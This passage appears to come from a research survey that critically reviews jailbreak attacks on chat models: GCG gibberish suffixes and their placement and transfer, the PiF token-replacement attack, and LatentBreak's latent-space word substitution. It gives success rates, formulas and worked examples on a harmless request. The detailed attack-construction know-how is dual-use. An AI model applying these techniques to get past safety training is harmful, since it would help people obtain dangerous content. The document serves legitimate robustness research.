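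Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, but their data cannot establish this because the three models differ in family and training as well as size. Their search also used only 100 test runs per step for 200 steps, about a thirteenth of the original budget, and may have been too short for the largest model. In two comparisons within the Llama-2 family, GCG succeeded more often on the larger model. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports success on 52% of requests with Llama-2-7B and 58% with Llama-2-13B. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports 58% and 74% for 20-token suffixes. Each study used only 50 requests, so these figures don't show that the larger model is weaker, but they provide no evidence that it is stronger.

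The difference between AdvBench and code is easier to trust, at least for Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-OSS-20B, because it appears within each model. Tan and colleagues suggest that models are worse at detecting harmful intent in programming tasks, but they did not test this explanation.

### Which tokens matter, and in what order

Only a few of the tokens in a gibberish suffix might contribute to the attack. Mu and colleagues tested this by giving each suffix position an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. During the search, a penalty lowered the weight of any token that didn't help reduce the loss. The program then deleted tokens with low weights and restored them if the loss rose.

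The method Mu and colleagues used could delete very few tokens. Across three models, it shortened 20-token suffixes by an average of 4.1%, or less than one token, and 30-token suffixes by 7.5%, or about two. The most compressible example went from 30 tokens to 18. The average attack success rate, measured by refusal keywords, stayed at 77% for the shorter suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the longer ones, which is within the margin of error. Punctuation and function words tended to receive lower weights than words with more content. Mu and colleagues padded the starting text with exclamation marks, and some of the spare tokens in the longer suffixes may be marks that were never replaced, since each of the 250 steps of ordinary GCG replaces at most one token.

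An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that the tokens in a GCG suffix work together, in a particular order, rather than each contributing on its own. They estimated how much each part of a prompt influences a model's interpretation of its intent by removing tokens and recording how the model's prediction changed. In a prompt with a 19-token GCG suffix, the suffix accounted for 63% of this influence on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the source model. When they swapped the suffix's two halves, its share fell to 40%, and they report that the model refused again.

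Lin and colleagues infer that a suffix depends on the exact order in which the source model processes its tokens, and that the search has overfitted the suffix to that model. This is plausible, but their evidence on order is one illustrated prompt with one suffix, and they give no success rate for swapped suffixes. The 63% also partly reflects the suffix's length, since it averages about 3% per suffix token, while each of the five words in the request had 7% or 8%. Their claim that the swap redirected the model to the harmful part of the request is not clearly supported either, because all five words gained between 4 and 7 percentage points and "to" gained the most.

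### Where the added tokens sit

GCG puts its tokens at the end of the request by convention. Jeong and colleagues compared positions on Llama-2-7B-Chat by inserting five tokens at every possible point in each of 50 requests and running 100 steps of GCG at each point. The point that gave the lowest loss varied between requests and was never the end. This is only modest evidence that the end is a poor position, because if each request had 15 equally good insertion points, the end would be best in about three of the 50. It is much stronger evidence that the end is not generally the best position.

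Jeong and colleagues then tested SlotGCG, which spreads 20 tokens over several points in the request. Averaged over six models, the success rate rose from 66.7% to 80.0%. They checked successes by hand after GPT-4 had screened them, so the figures are less likely to count empty agreement as success. Nearly all of the gain came from three Llama models, where rates rose by 20 to 28 percentage points. Vicuna-7B gained 6 points, and Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5 gained nothing. Testing only suffixes can therefore make some models look more robust than they are. The text is still gibberish in places, and a perplexity filter stopped every attack.

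Spreading the tokens through the request also breaks up the original sentence, which GCG leaves intact. For example, "How do I lantern bake seven a cake?" keeps all the original words in order but puts unrelated words between them.

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, compared only the two ends. They optimised tokens either before or after each of 100 requests, and used GPT-4 as the judge:

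| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request | Optimised before, tried in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% | 99% |

Neither position is better overall. In the last column, an attack succeeds if the tokens work in either position, so part of the column's advantage comes from having two attempts.

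In a language model, a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token influences the one being processed. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traced the effect of GCG to the few fixed tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. At those tokens, the suffix receives an unusually large share of attention and the request receives a smaller share. This imbalance is greater for suffixes that work on more requests. Jeong and colleagues likewise found that insertion points that received more attention from these tokens tended to give a lower loss.

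Tokens added at the front fit this account less well. On Llama-2-7B, Eddoubi and colleagues found that most layers gave more attention to the request than to the added tokens, even when the attack succeeded. The added tokens received more attention only in earlier layers. Drawing attention away from the request may explain successful suffixes, but it cannot be necessary for every jailbreak of this kind.

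### Transfer to other models

For their transfer attacks, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on commercial models with 388 instructions. The share of instructions for which at least one suffix worked was 86.6% with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. The best single suffix worked on 34.5% of instructions with GPT-4, compared with 8.0% without a suffix. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output.

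Two of their results show the drawbacks of relying on gibberish. Joining three suffixes raised success on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the prompt and responded with a request for clarification. In a run on four source models, success on other models rose during the first half of the search, then declined because the later steps fitted the suffix to peculiarities of the source models. The loss on the source models did not go back up during this decline.

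A suffix's success rate also depends partly on how the test requests are phrased. One of the researchers reworded by hand the requests on which the attack had failed with GPT-3.5, spending no more than 30 seconds on each. The attack then succeeded on nearly all of them.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar loss of effect in the prompt they illustrated, where the suffix had 63% of the influence on Llama-2-7B-Chat but only 35% on Llama-2-13B-Chat. Across all of AdvBench, with success judged by refusal phrases, suffixes from the smaller model succeeded on 1.4% of requests to the larger one but on 92.3% of requests to Vicuna-13B. Overfitting to the source model cannot explain such a wide range by itself. The target's general resistance to attacks must also matter, and Vicuna is known to be easy to jailbreak.

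Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied transfer on a much larger scale, with 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models. They used the refusal direction $\mathbf{v}$, which is the difference between a model's average internal activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones. If $\mathbf{a}$ denotes the activations for a prompt and $\mathbf{a}'$ those for the same prompt with a suffix, the push of the suffix is

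$$\Delta = \langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{v} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}', \mathbf{v} \rangle$$

A large positive value means the suffix has moved the model's internal state far from refusal. Suffixes with a stronger push transferred better, and requests that lay less along the refusal direction before the suffix was added were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred from one to the other. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others.

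Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama 3.2. The results of Eddoubi and colleagues fit this pattern, since tokens from the other four models succeeded on at most 1% of requests to Llama-2-7B, even when the researchers tried both positions.

The best evidence on more recent commercial models comes from the related problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B against seven other models. They succeeded in 24% to 30% of cases on the much larger Qwen3-235B, but in less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

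## Replacing neutral tokens with a masked language model (PiF)

Lin and colleagues designed Perceived-importance Flatten (PiF) because they had seen GCG attacks transfer poorly. PiF edits the request itself, one token at a time, usually with replacements from BERT, rather than adding an optimised suffix. Unlike the mask-and-fill attacks on classifiers, it starts with the least important tokens, so the words that carry the attack intent are more likely to remain. The attacker needs a source model and the target's replies, but not the target's weights.

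### Measuring perceived importance

To find out how much each token contributes to a model's reading of a request, Lin and colleagues add a short sentence after it, "This intent is ___". They record the score that the model gives every vocabulary entry for the blank, then remove one token from the request and record the scores again. If $z(S)$ is the list of scores for request $S$, and $S_{\setminus i}$ is the request without token $i$, the token's perceived importance is the size of the change:

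$$I_i = \lVert z(S) - z(S_{\setminus i}) \rVert$$

A softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 100%. The measure resembles the deletion test in TextFooler and BAE but uses the predicted intent instead of a label. It also works on causal models, because the blank comes last, so the model can fill it by predicting the next token.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the measure with one five-word harmful request. In Llama-2-7B, the base model without safety training, each word had between 19% and 22% of the importance. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two words that make the request harmful together had 58%, and no other word had more than 16%. Those two words also had 58% in Llama-2-13B-Chat, but it was split differently between them.

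They conclude that the base model understands the words but cannot recognize the intent behind them, and that safety training adds this ability. One request is weak evidence for this. The shares could also be even because a base model does not treat the added sentence as a comment on the request, so removing any word would change the prediction by a similar amount.

### One replacement, step by step

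Each round of PiF attempts one replacement in three stages. Suppose the request is "How do I bake a cake?" and the source model is BERT. All numbers in this example are invented.

In the first stage, PiF measures the importance of each token. "Cake" accounts for 31% of the total, "bake" 26%, "how" 13%, "do" 11%, "I" 10% and "a" 9%. PiF shortlists the least important tokens, here "do", "I" and "a", and draws one at random, for example "do". It is more likely to draw the less important ones.

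In the second stage, it hides that token and asks BERT to fill "How ___ I bake a cake?" Tokens already in the text are not allowed, and punctuation marks and word fragments can only replace their own kind. PiF tries each candidate $m$ in the sentence and keeps the one that most changes the predicted intent:

$$m^\star = \arg\max_m \sum_{k \in K} \big( z_k(S) - z_k(S_{i \to m}) \big)^2$$

Here $S_{i \to m}$ is the sentence with $m$ in place of token $i$, and $K$ contains the source model's top guesses for the blank after "This intent is". The paper uses ten guesses, but two are enough for the example:

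| Word in the gap | Score for "simple" | Score for "sweet" | Change in predicted intent | Similarity to the current sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do (current) | 5.0 | 4.0 | – | – |
| can | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| did | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| should | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 0.93 |

"Should" causes the largest change. In the third stage, PiF checks whether the whole sentence is similar enough to the previous version. The sentence with "should" passes the paper's threshold of 0.9, so the next round starts from "How should I bake a cake?" If it had failed, PiF would have left the sentence unchanged for that round.

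The formula squares the differences, so it measures how far the predicted intent moves but not in which direction. A word that makes "criminal" a more likely filler could score as well as one that makes it less likely.

The similarity check is also weak because it compares each new version only with the previous one, not with the original request, so several small changes can add up to a large one. For example, "bake a cake" might become "make a cake" in one round and "cut a cake" in a later one, with both changes passing the check.

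PiF also has no rule that protects the words carrying the request's intent. It relies on BERT to rank those words as important, and BERT's ranking may differ from the target model's. In the paper's walkthrough, BERT ranked the verb of the harmful request among the three least important tokens, and the verb had a 30% chance of being chosen for replacement. Llama-2-13B-Chat had ranked the same verb as the most important word.

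### Replacements that are not synonyms

Lin and colleagues call the replacements synonyms, but PiF does not require them to be. In the walkthrough, BERT's candidates for "to" are "the", "we", "i", "and" and "in", and PiF chooses "the". As in BAE, BERT predicts words that might fit the masked position without access to the original word. The replacement may still pass the similarity check because changing a single function word has little effect on a sentence-level score.

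The sample prompts in the paper's appendix include one replacement with a near-synonym, "data" for "information". Other replacements, such as "the" for "instructions" and "but" for "rewards", leave the sentences garbled. PiF can also replace part of a word, because it works on BERT's tokens. In a later sample, it changed "tutorial" to "tutortest". PiF is therefore better described as token-level than word-level perturbation, even though many of its replacements are whole words.

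The attack can still work when the grammar is poor, since a chat model can often work out what a clumsy request means. But if PiF can replace "to" or "instructions" with "the", its success does not show that safety training fails on synonyms.

### Why even importance might transfer better

Lin and colleagues argue that GCG and similar attacks work by adding a suffix that creates one strong distraction, which may have less influence on other models. They found the same weakness in PAIR, which surrounds the request with readable text. In their example, that text accounted for 67% of the importance on Llama-2-7B-Chat but only 43% on Llama-2-13B-Chat.

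PiF is meant to spread importance evenly over the whole request, so the attack should lose only a little of its effect if a model interprets one token differently. It also has no long suffix or fixed target phrase for the search to overfit. Lin and colleagues measured each token's importance in the source and target models and summed the absolute differences. The total was 12,936 for GCG, 9,265 for PAIR and 1,868 for PiF.

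These totals favour short prompts, because every extra token adds to the sum. PAIR's example prompt added 130 tokens to a request of five words, so length alone might explain why its total is five times PiF's. Length is less likely to explain why GCG's total is seven times PiF's, because a 20-token suffix makes a request of a dozen words only about two or three times as long.

The measure also predicts transfer poorly. PAIR's total is much closer to GCG's than to PiF's, but PAIR succeeded on 56.2% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat and GCG on 1.4%.

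Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, searched for suffixes using a model's output scores. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the source model, but those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. This fits the claim that long strings overfit.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* supports the idea of a single strong distraction. The researchers took the attention output at the tokens just before the reply in successful GCG attacks and copied it into failed ones. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Neither experiment tested whether an even spread of importance transfers better.

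It is also unclear why changes that alter BERT's prediction of intent should stop a chat model from detecting a harmful request. BERT, the source model, has had no safety training, and in the Llama 2 comparison the model without safety training spread importance evenly across tokens from the start. Lin and colleagues do show one prompt for which importance became nearly even on Llama-2-13B-Chat.

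BERT-Large even did slightly better as a source model (100% success) than Llama-2-7B-Chat (97.7%), a close relative of the target. Lin and colleagues suggest that masked models are better at judging the role of individual tokens. It is also possible that the choice of tokens matters less than they believe.

### Success rates and harm scores

The main tests used the 520 requests in AdvBench, with no defence beyond each model's own training. Lin and colleagues judged success by checking replies for refusal phrases, and also had GPT-3.5 score each reply for harm from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a refusal or a change of subject, 2 means a warning or only general information, and 5 means full compliance with the request.

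The last column of the table is an upper limit on the share of replies that scored 5, calculated from the mean. If every reply scored either 1 or 5, a mean of 3 would imply that half scored 5. Any scores in between would make the true share lower.

| Target model | Success by refusal phrases | Mean harm score | Largest possible share scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100.0% | 3.87 | 72% |
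| GPT-4 | 97.7% | 2.53 | 38% |
| o1-preview | 93.1% | 2.50 | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80.4% | 2.45 | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4% | 1.74 | 19% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the refusal phrases in about four out of five replies, but its mean score is below the score for a reply with only general information. Most of the replies counted as successes therefore cannot have fully answered the request. Developers have since replaced all four commercial models in the table, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

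PiF's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 97.7% to 63.6% when success also required GPT-4 to judge the reply harmful. Even the lower rate came from a search that used the judge's verdict, so PiF could keep trying after the judge rejected a reply. The judge was given the reply but not the request, as was the GPT-4o judge that Tan and colleagues used.

The stricter measure also narrows PiF's lead over other attacks. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, scored 71.6% by refusal phrases and 58.9% with the harm judge. Lin and colleagues took these figures from the paper that introduced ReNeLLM, so the comparison is not controlled. They ran PAIR themselves, and on GPT-4 it scored 85.6% by refusal phrases, with a mean harm score of 2.16. PiF has a modest advantage there. GCG did much worse, scoring 27.2%, or 46.9% with the settings its inventors recommend.

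PiF also needs little time and few queries. With BERT as the source model, an attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat took an average of 1.4 seconds and 2.9 queries, whereas GCG took 494 seconds.

PiF submits a new version of the request after each round, with up to 20 rounds for most targets and 50 for the GPT models, so a request could succeed on any of several attempts. When Lin and colleagues ran seven rounds on the source model alone and then queried Llama-2-13B-Chat only once, the success rate fell from 100% to 72.7%.

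The PiF paper does not report how often the unaltered request would succeed with the same number of attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes such a control for other attacks. Across six models, about 13% to 14% of plain harmful requests succeeded on one try, and 23% to 34% succeeded at least once within the query budget. On Vicuna, 58% to 94% succeeded at least once within the budget, but on Llama 2 at most 9% did. Repetition could therefore account for much of PiF's 99.8% success rate on Vicuna-13B, but for very little of its result on Llama 2.

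### Dialogue labels and an agreeable opening

Besides the edited request, all five sample prompts in the paper's appendix include labels that format the text as a conversation between a person and an assistant, and they end with the first words of a reply that agrees to the request. In the cake example, the question would appear as the person's turn, followed by the start of a recipe.

The PiF algorithm, as described, has no step that inserts these labels or the opening, and its output has the same number of tokens as the original request. Lin and colleagues varied the source model, the search settings and the wording of "This intent is ___". They did not test PiF without these additions, or test them with an unedited request.

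Both additions could have a large effect. The opening may exploit the weakness that Qi and colleagues described, although here the compliant tokens are in the user's message rather than the model's reply. In all four samples from open-weight models, the reply starts mid-sentence and completes the opening supplied in the prompt. One of these prompts, for Llama-3.1-8B, changes only "information" to "data" in the request, and that swap is unlikely to be the main reason the model complied.

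*ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which studies a different attack, reports that the layout of the conversation affects the attack's success even when the content stays the same.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a different attack with and without the chat template, the fixed formatting that separates a user's message from the model's reply. In one of two conditions, using the template lowered the attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 57.9% to 18.2% but raised it on Qwen3-4B from 32.6% to 65.5%. The effect of PiF's labels might also differ between models.

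Lin and colleagues found that a very strict similarity threshold, which blocks many replacements, substantially reduced success. This suggests that the replacements contribute, since the threshold should have made little difference if the labels and opening explained all of the success. But it doesn't show that flattening importance helps, because a strict threshold also means that the attack tries fewer different versions of the prompt on the target. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the labels and opening, replacing neutral tokens at random and allowing the same number of attempts.

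The published success rates show that the prompt as a whole worked on the models of the time. Until someone runs such a test, it is unclear how much token replacement contributed.

### A second set of results

The paper's first author also describes PiF in a doctoral thesis. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, used more candidates per round and a lower similarity threshold of 0.85, and allowed 50 rounds for every target. These settings give the search more freedom, yet the results on open-weight models are weaker:

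| Target model | Success, paper | Success, thesis | Harm score, paper | Harm score, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100.0% | 83.8% | 3.87 | 2.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 98.5% | 4.30 | 2.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 99.2% | 4.01 | 3.40 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99.8% | 99.2% | 4.63 | 4.22 |

The average number of queries to Llama-2-13B-Chat rose from 2.9 to 21.9. With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the source model, the attack's success rate against that model was 51.3%, compared with 97.7% in the paper. The figures for the commercial models are the same in both, despite the different settings.

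Lin does not explain the differences. For the one-query test, the text of the thesis gives a success rate of about 30% and a harm score of about 1.6, but its table repeats the paper's 72.7% and 3.05.

In three of the thesis's five sample prompts, PiF has replaced some tokens in the labels and opening, so these must have been in the text before the search began. In the paper's samples, the labels and opening are intact. If the opening is important to the attack, damage to it could be one reason for the lower success rates, though the looser similarity threshold could also have distorted more of the requests.

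Some of the thesis's sample replies also don't address the original request. Llama-3.1-8B answered a request about a weapon with a vinegar and baking soda experiment. In another sample, the edits turned a request for advice on hurting people into a question about how injuries happen, and Llama-2-13B-Chat listed causes such as neglect and accidents at work. A check for refusal phrases could still count both replies as successes.

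PiF does not seem to have been independently replicated. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to reproduce 30 published jailbreaks, but PiF was not among them. The success rates of the reproductions differed from the original rates by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For five of the attacks, average success was 66.5% when the agents worked from the paper alone and 86.3% when they also used the original code, mainly because the code specified small details that the papers had left open, such as default settings and the exact form of the prompt. Someone who rebuilt PiF from its published algorithm would leave out the labels and the opening.

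## Word substitution guided by the model's internal state (LatentBreak)

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name that, like PiF, replaces words inside the request. PiF picks words by their effect on a source model and compares each new version of the request only with the previous one, whereas LatentBreak measures the effect on the target model and compares every version with the original. LatentBreak needs white-box access because it reads the numbers that the target computes while processing a prompt.

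### Moving a prompt towards the harmless average

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that represents the prompt. Let $z^{(l)}(p)$ be the representation of prompt $p$ at layer $l$. LatentBreak first averages the representations of a set $D$ of harmless prompts. Mura and colleagues used 128 from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The average is the centroid:

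$$\mu = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p_h \in D} z^{(l)}(p_h)$$

The distance of any prompt from the centroid is then

$$d(p) = \lVert z^{(l)}(p) - \mu \rVert_2$$

LatentBreak goes through the request word by word, and a substitution model suggests up to 20 replacements for each. It keeps a replacement if the distance is smaller than the smallest so far and an intent judge, GPT-4o-mini, finds that the new version still asks for the same thing as the original. After each pass, the method sends the edited request to the target, and another judge decides whether the reply fulfils the original request. If it does not, the method makes another pass, up to a limit of 30.

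Real representations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose three harmless prompts, about knitting, rivers and poetry, have the representations (4, 1), (6, 0) and (5, 2). Their centroid is (5, 1). The refused request "How do I bake a cake?" is at (1, 4), so its distance is $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$. LatentBreak tries four substitutes for "bake":

| Substitute | Representation | Distance | Same intent? | Result |
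|---|---|---|---|---|
| cook | (1, 5) | 5.66 | not checked | rejected |
| make | (2, 4) | 4.24 | yes | kept |
| cut | (4, 2) | 1.41 | no | rejected |
| prepare | (2, 3) | 3.61 | yes | kept, replacing "make" |

"Cut" moves the request closest to the centroid because a question about cutting a cake is harmless. Selecting by distance alone would therefore favour prompts that have lost the original intent. The search then moves to the word "cake", starting from "How do I prepare a cake?" at a distance of 3.61.

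LatentBreak tries to replace every word, including those that carry the attack intent, without a ranking step like those in BERT-Attack and PiF. Only the intent judge prevents substitutions that would lose that intent.

The distance also reflects every difference between a prompt and the harmless average, including topic and style. If only the first coordinate in the example affected refusal, moving from (1, 4) to (1, 1) would cut the distance from 5 to 4 without making refusal less likely.

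The choice of layer also matters. Mura and colleagues tried every layer of each target model on 50 AdvBench requests, looking for a high success rate and a wide gap between the harmful and harmless averages. They chose the last layer for seven of the 13 models. The main exception was Vicuna-13B, for which they chose layer 11 of 40.

### What the intent judge accepts

The intent judge decides whether two prompts share the same main goal. Its instructions are to ignore differences in wording, style and minor details, and to accept the new prompt if one could reasonably argue that both would lead to similar outcomes. It should reject the new prompt if the goals or topics clearly differ, or if the new prompt adds a negation or repeats a word for no reason.

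The instructions include harmless examples. A story about a lost dog finding its home counts as having the same intent as a tale about a pet's journey back to its family, although the second doesn't specify a dog. A list of cake ingredients and an explanation of the chemistry of baking count as having different intents.

"Intent preserved" is thus a weaker claim than "same meaning". Some tolerance is reasonable, but it also lets a request become vaguer or more innocent. For example, Mura and colleagues present as a successful jailbreak a sample in which a request to forge a document becomes a question about how to compose it. The printed part of the reply lists what a genuine document of that kind would contain.

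Comparing each version with the original prevents the gradual drift that PiF allows. The final judge also receives the original request, unlike the harm judge that Lin and colleagues used for PiF on GPT-4. However, the paper reports no human ratings of whether the prompts kept their original intent, so the evidence that they did comes mainly from automated judges.

### Success rates without a defence

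The main test used 159 requests from HarmBench and the HarmBench classifier as the final judge. The table shows the ten targets that had no special training against jailbreaks, with GCG for comparison. The last column gives the increase in average tokens per prompt.

| Target model | Unmodified request | GCG | LatentBreak | Growth in length with LatentBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 43.4% | 79.3% | 87.4% | 6% |
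| Mistral-7B | 17.0% | 79.9% | 75.5% | 11% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.0% | 89.9% | 74.8% | 6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9.4% | 25.2% | 61.6% | 14% |
| Gemma-7B | 8.8% | 13.8% | 59.8% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 40.3% | 54.7% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.3% | 35.9% | 33.3% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 28.3% | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 32.7% | 10.7% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 27% |

LatentBreak has its highest success rate on Qwen-7B, but that model already complied with 43.4% of the requests before any words were changed. On GPT-OSS-20B, LatentBreak succeeded on 17 requests, compared with one for the original wording.

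The prompts grew by only a few tokens. For Llama-3.2-3B, the paper's main table gives a 112% increase, but its token counts, 16.5 before and 19.4 after, give 18%. GCG's suffixes more than doubled the length of the prompt.

When the targets had no extra defence, LatentBreak had the highest success rate of the five white-box attacks tested on only two of the ten models, Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The Simple Adaptive Attack, which combines a long fixed template with an optimised suffix, succeeded on 91.2% of requests to Llama-3-8B, though its prompts were nearly 29 times as long as the originals. LatentBreak's main advantage is that its short prompts kept most of their success rate when a perplexity filter screened them.

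Some of the rates are uncertain. A second table covering the same 159 requests gives 19.5% instead of 28.3% for Llama-3-8B and 49.1% instead of 61.6% for Phi-3-mini, and the paper does not explain the differences. The HarmBench classifier also determined when the search stopped, so any reply it wrongly classed as harmful was recorded as a success. Mura and colleagues also checked Llama-2-7B with a GPT-4 judge, which gave a similar rate of 12.0%.

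As with PiF, repeated attempts may explain part of the gain. LatentBreak could try up to 30 versions of each request, while the baseline had only the original wording. Comparing LatentBreak with random word substitution, using the same intent judge and number of attempts, would show how much the guidance adds.

LatentBreak's usefulness against closed models is unknown. Mura and colleagues did not test whether prompts built on one model work on another, and list this as a question for future work.

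### Infilling against suggestions from a chat model

Mura and colleagues also tested how much the substitution model and the guiding signal matter, using 50 AdvBench requests and seven targets. They took substitutes either from GPT-4o-mini, which they asked for words that keep the meaning, or from ModernBERT, a newer masked language model of the same type as BERT. From ModernBERT, they took the most probable fillers for the hidden word. Few jailbreak studies have directly compared infilling with another source of words.

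| Target model | Unmodified request | Guided by agreeable opening | Guided by internal distance, ModernBERT | Guided by internal distance, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 8% | 60% | 54% |
| Qwen-7B | 20% | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0% | 10% | 48% | 54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 24% | 30% | 48% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 14% | 24% | 46% | 58% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 16% |

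With internal guidance, GPT-4o-mini's words did better than ModernBERT's on six of the seven models. Across all 350 jailbreak attempts, GPT-4o-mini's words succeeded 170 times and ModernBERT's 135 times. The differences on single models are less certain because each request accounts for two percentage points. ModernBERT led by three requests on Gemma-7B, and GPT-4o-mini led by 12 on Vicuna-13B.

As in the attacks on classifiers, the most likely weakness of ModernBERT's candidates is that the original word is hidden from the model. Research on lexical substitution, which means replacing a word in a sentence with a suitable alternative, supports this. In *Swords*, Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) built a test from 1,132 words in context and asked annotators whether they would consider using each substitute if they had written the sentence. They scored the top ten suggestions from several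 models, combining how many were acceptable with how many of the acceptable words they included. BERT scored 10.7 with the word hidden and 15.7 with it visible, while GPT-3 scored 22.7.

When Lee and colleagues ignored suggestions that the annotators had never rated, the scores were much closer, at 30.9, 31.7 and 34.6. This suggests that BERT finds good substitutes when the word is hidden, but ranks unsuitable words above them, which keeps them out of the top ten. The same problem would hurt LatentBreak, which considers at most 20 candidates per word. If the intent judge rejects most of them, few are left that could reduce the distance. Mura and colleagues found that, on average, prompts built with GPT-4o-mini came closer to the centroid and needed fewer passes.

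The length of the replacements may also matter. In some of the paper's samples, a short phrase replaces a single word, such as "thoroughly described" for "detailed". A masked model that fills one position with one token cannot make that change.

GPT-4o-mini had another possible advantage because it was also the intent judge. It may have approved its own suggestions more readily than ModernBERT's. A different intent judge would have made the comparison fairer.

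The result applies only to plain masking. Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, observed that leaving the word visible also has a drawback, because the model then suggests only close synonyms and other forms of the same word. Their method, ConCat, shows the masked model the complete sentence and a copy with the word hidden. This still sometimes produced antonyms, so they added a dictionary filter. *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (2022) compares several other ways to give a model information about the word it must replace. Nobody appears to have tried these methods in LatentBreak, and they might reduce the gap.

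### Internal distance against an agreeable opening

To test the guiding signal, Mura and colleagues built a variant called LogitBreak. It uses the same substitution process and intent judge, but keeps a substitute if it makes an agreeable opening such as "Sure" more probable, as GCG also aims to do. The success rate on Gemma-7B was 8% with this signal and 54% with internal distance. Averaged over the seven models, the rates were 17% and 49%, compared with 9% for the unmodified requests.

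The signal used to choose substitutions appears to matter more than the source of the candidate words. Choosing among ModernBERT's candidates by internal distance averaged 39% and beat LogitBreak on every model.

One possible explanation is that synonyms have too little influence on the probability of a fixed phrase. GCG can use any token in the vocabulary to raise that probability, but LogitBreak has to choose from a few words with similar meanings. A model may also comply without starting its reply with the fixed phrase, and internal distance can reflect progress towards compliance however the reply is worded.

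However, the comparison may favour internal distance. Mura and colleagues chose each model's layer partly by attack success on 50 AdvBench requests, and the comparison also used 50 AdvBench requests. If these were the same requests, LatentBreak was tuned on the requests used to test it. LogitBreak may also have accepted fewer substitutes and so tried fewer distinct prompts on the target. The random control described above would also help test this.

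Internal and output signals are also less distinct than they seem, because the chosen layer for Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B was the last. At the end of a prompt, a model uses this layer to compute the probabilities for the first token of its reply. If LatentBreak reads the representation at that point, it compares the model's whole prediction with its average prediction for harmless prompts, whereas LogitBreak evaluates only one phrase.

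### Does the model still recognise the harm?

Mura and colleagues describe LatentBreak as moving prompts towards the region of harmless requests. This does not necessarily mean the model classifies the request as harmless.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the internal representations of three chat models at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's message, the representations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the last token of the chat template that follows, by whether the model would refuse. When a model accepted a harmful request, the request's representation resembled those of other harmful requests at the first point but those of accepted harmless requests at the second.

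To show that harmfulness and refusal are distinct signals, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether harmless prompts could cause harm. Shifting the internal state toward harmfulness made the models begin to answer that the prompts could, while shifting it toward refusal generally left the answer at "No". They also found that GCG suffixes weakened the refusal signal, but in some cases the model still represented the request as harmful.

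LatentBreak's formulas specify a layer but not a token position. If the method measures the distance to the centroid at the end of the template, a short distance may only show that the model is about to comply. Measuring successful LatentBreak prompts at both positions would show whether the new words hide the harm from the model or only prevent the refusal.

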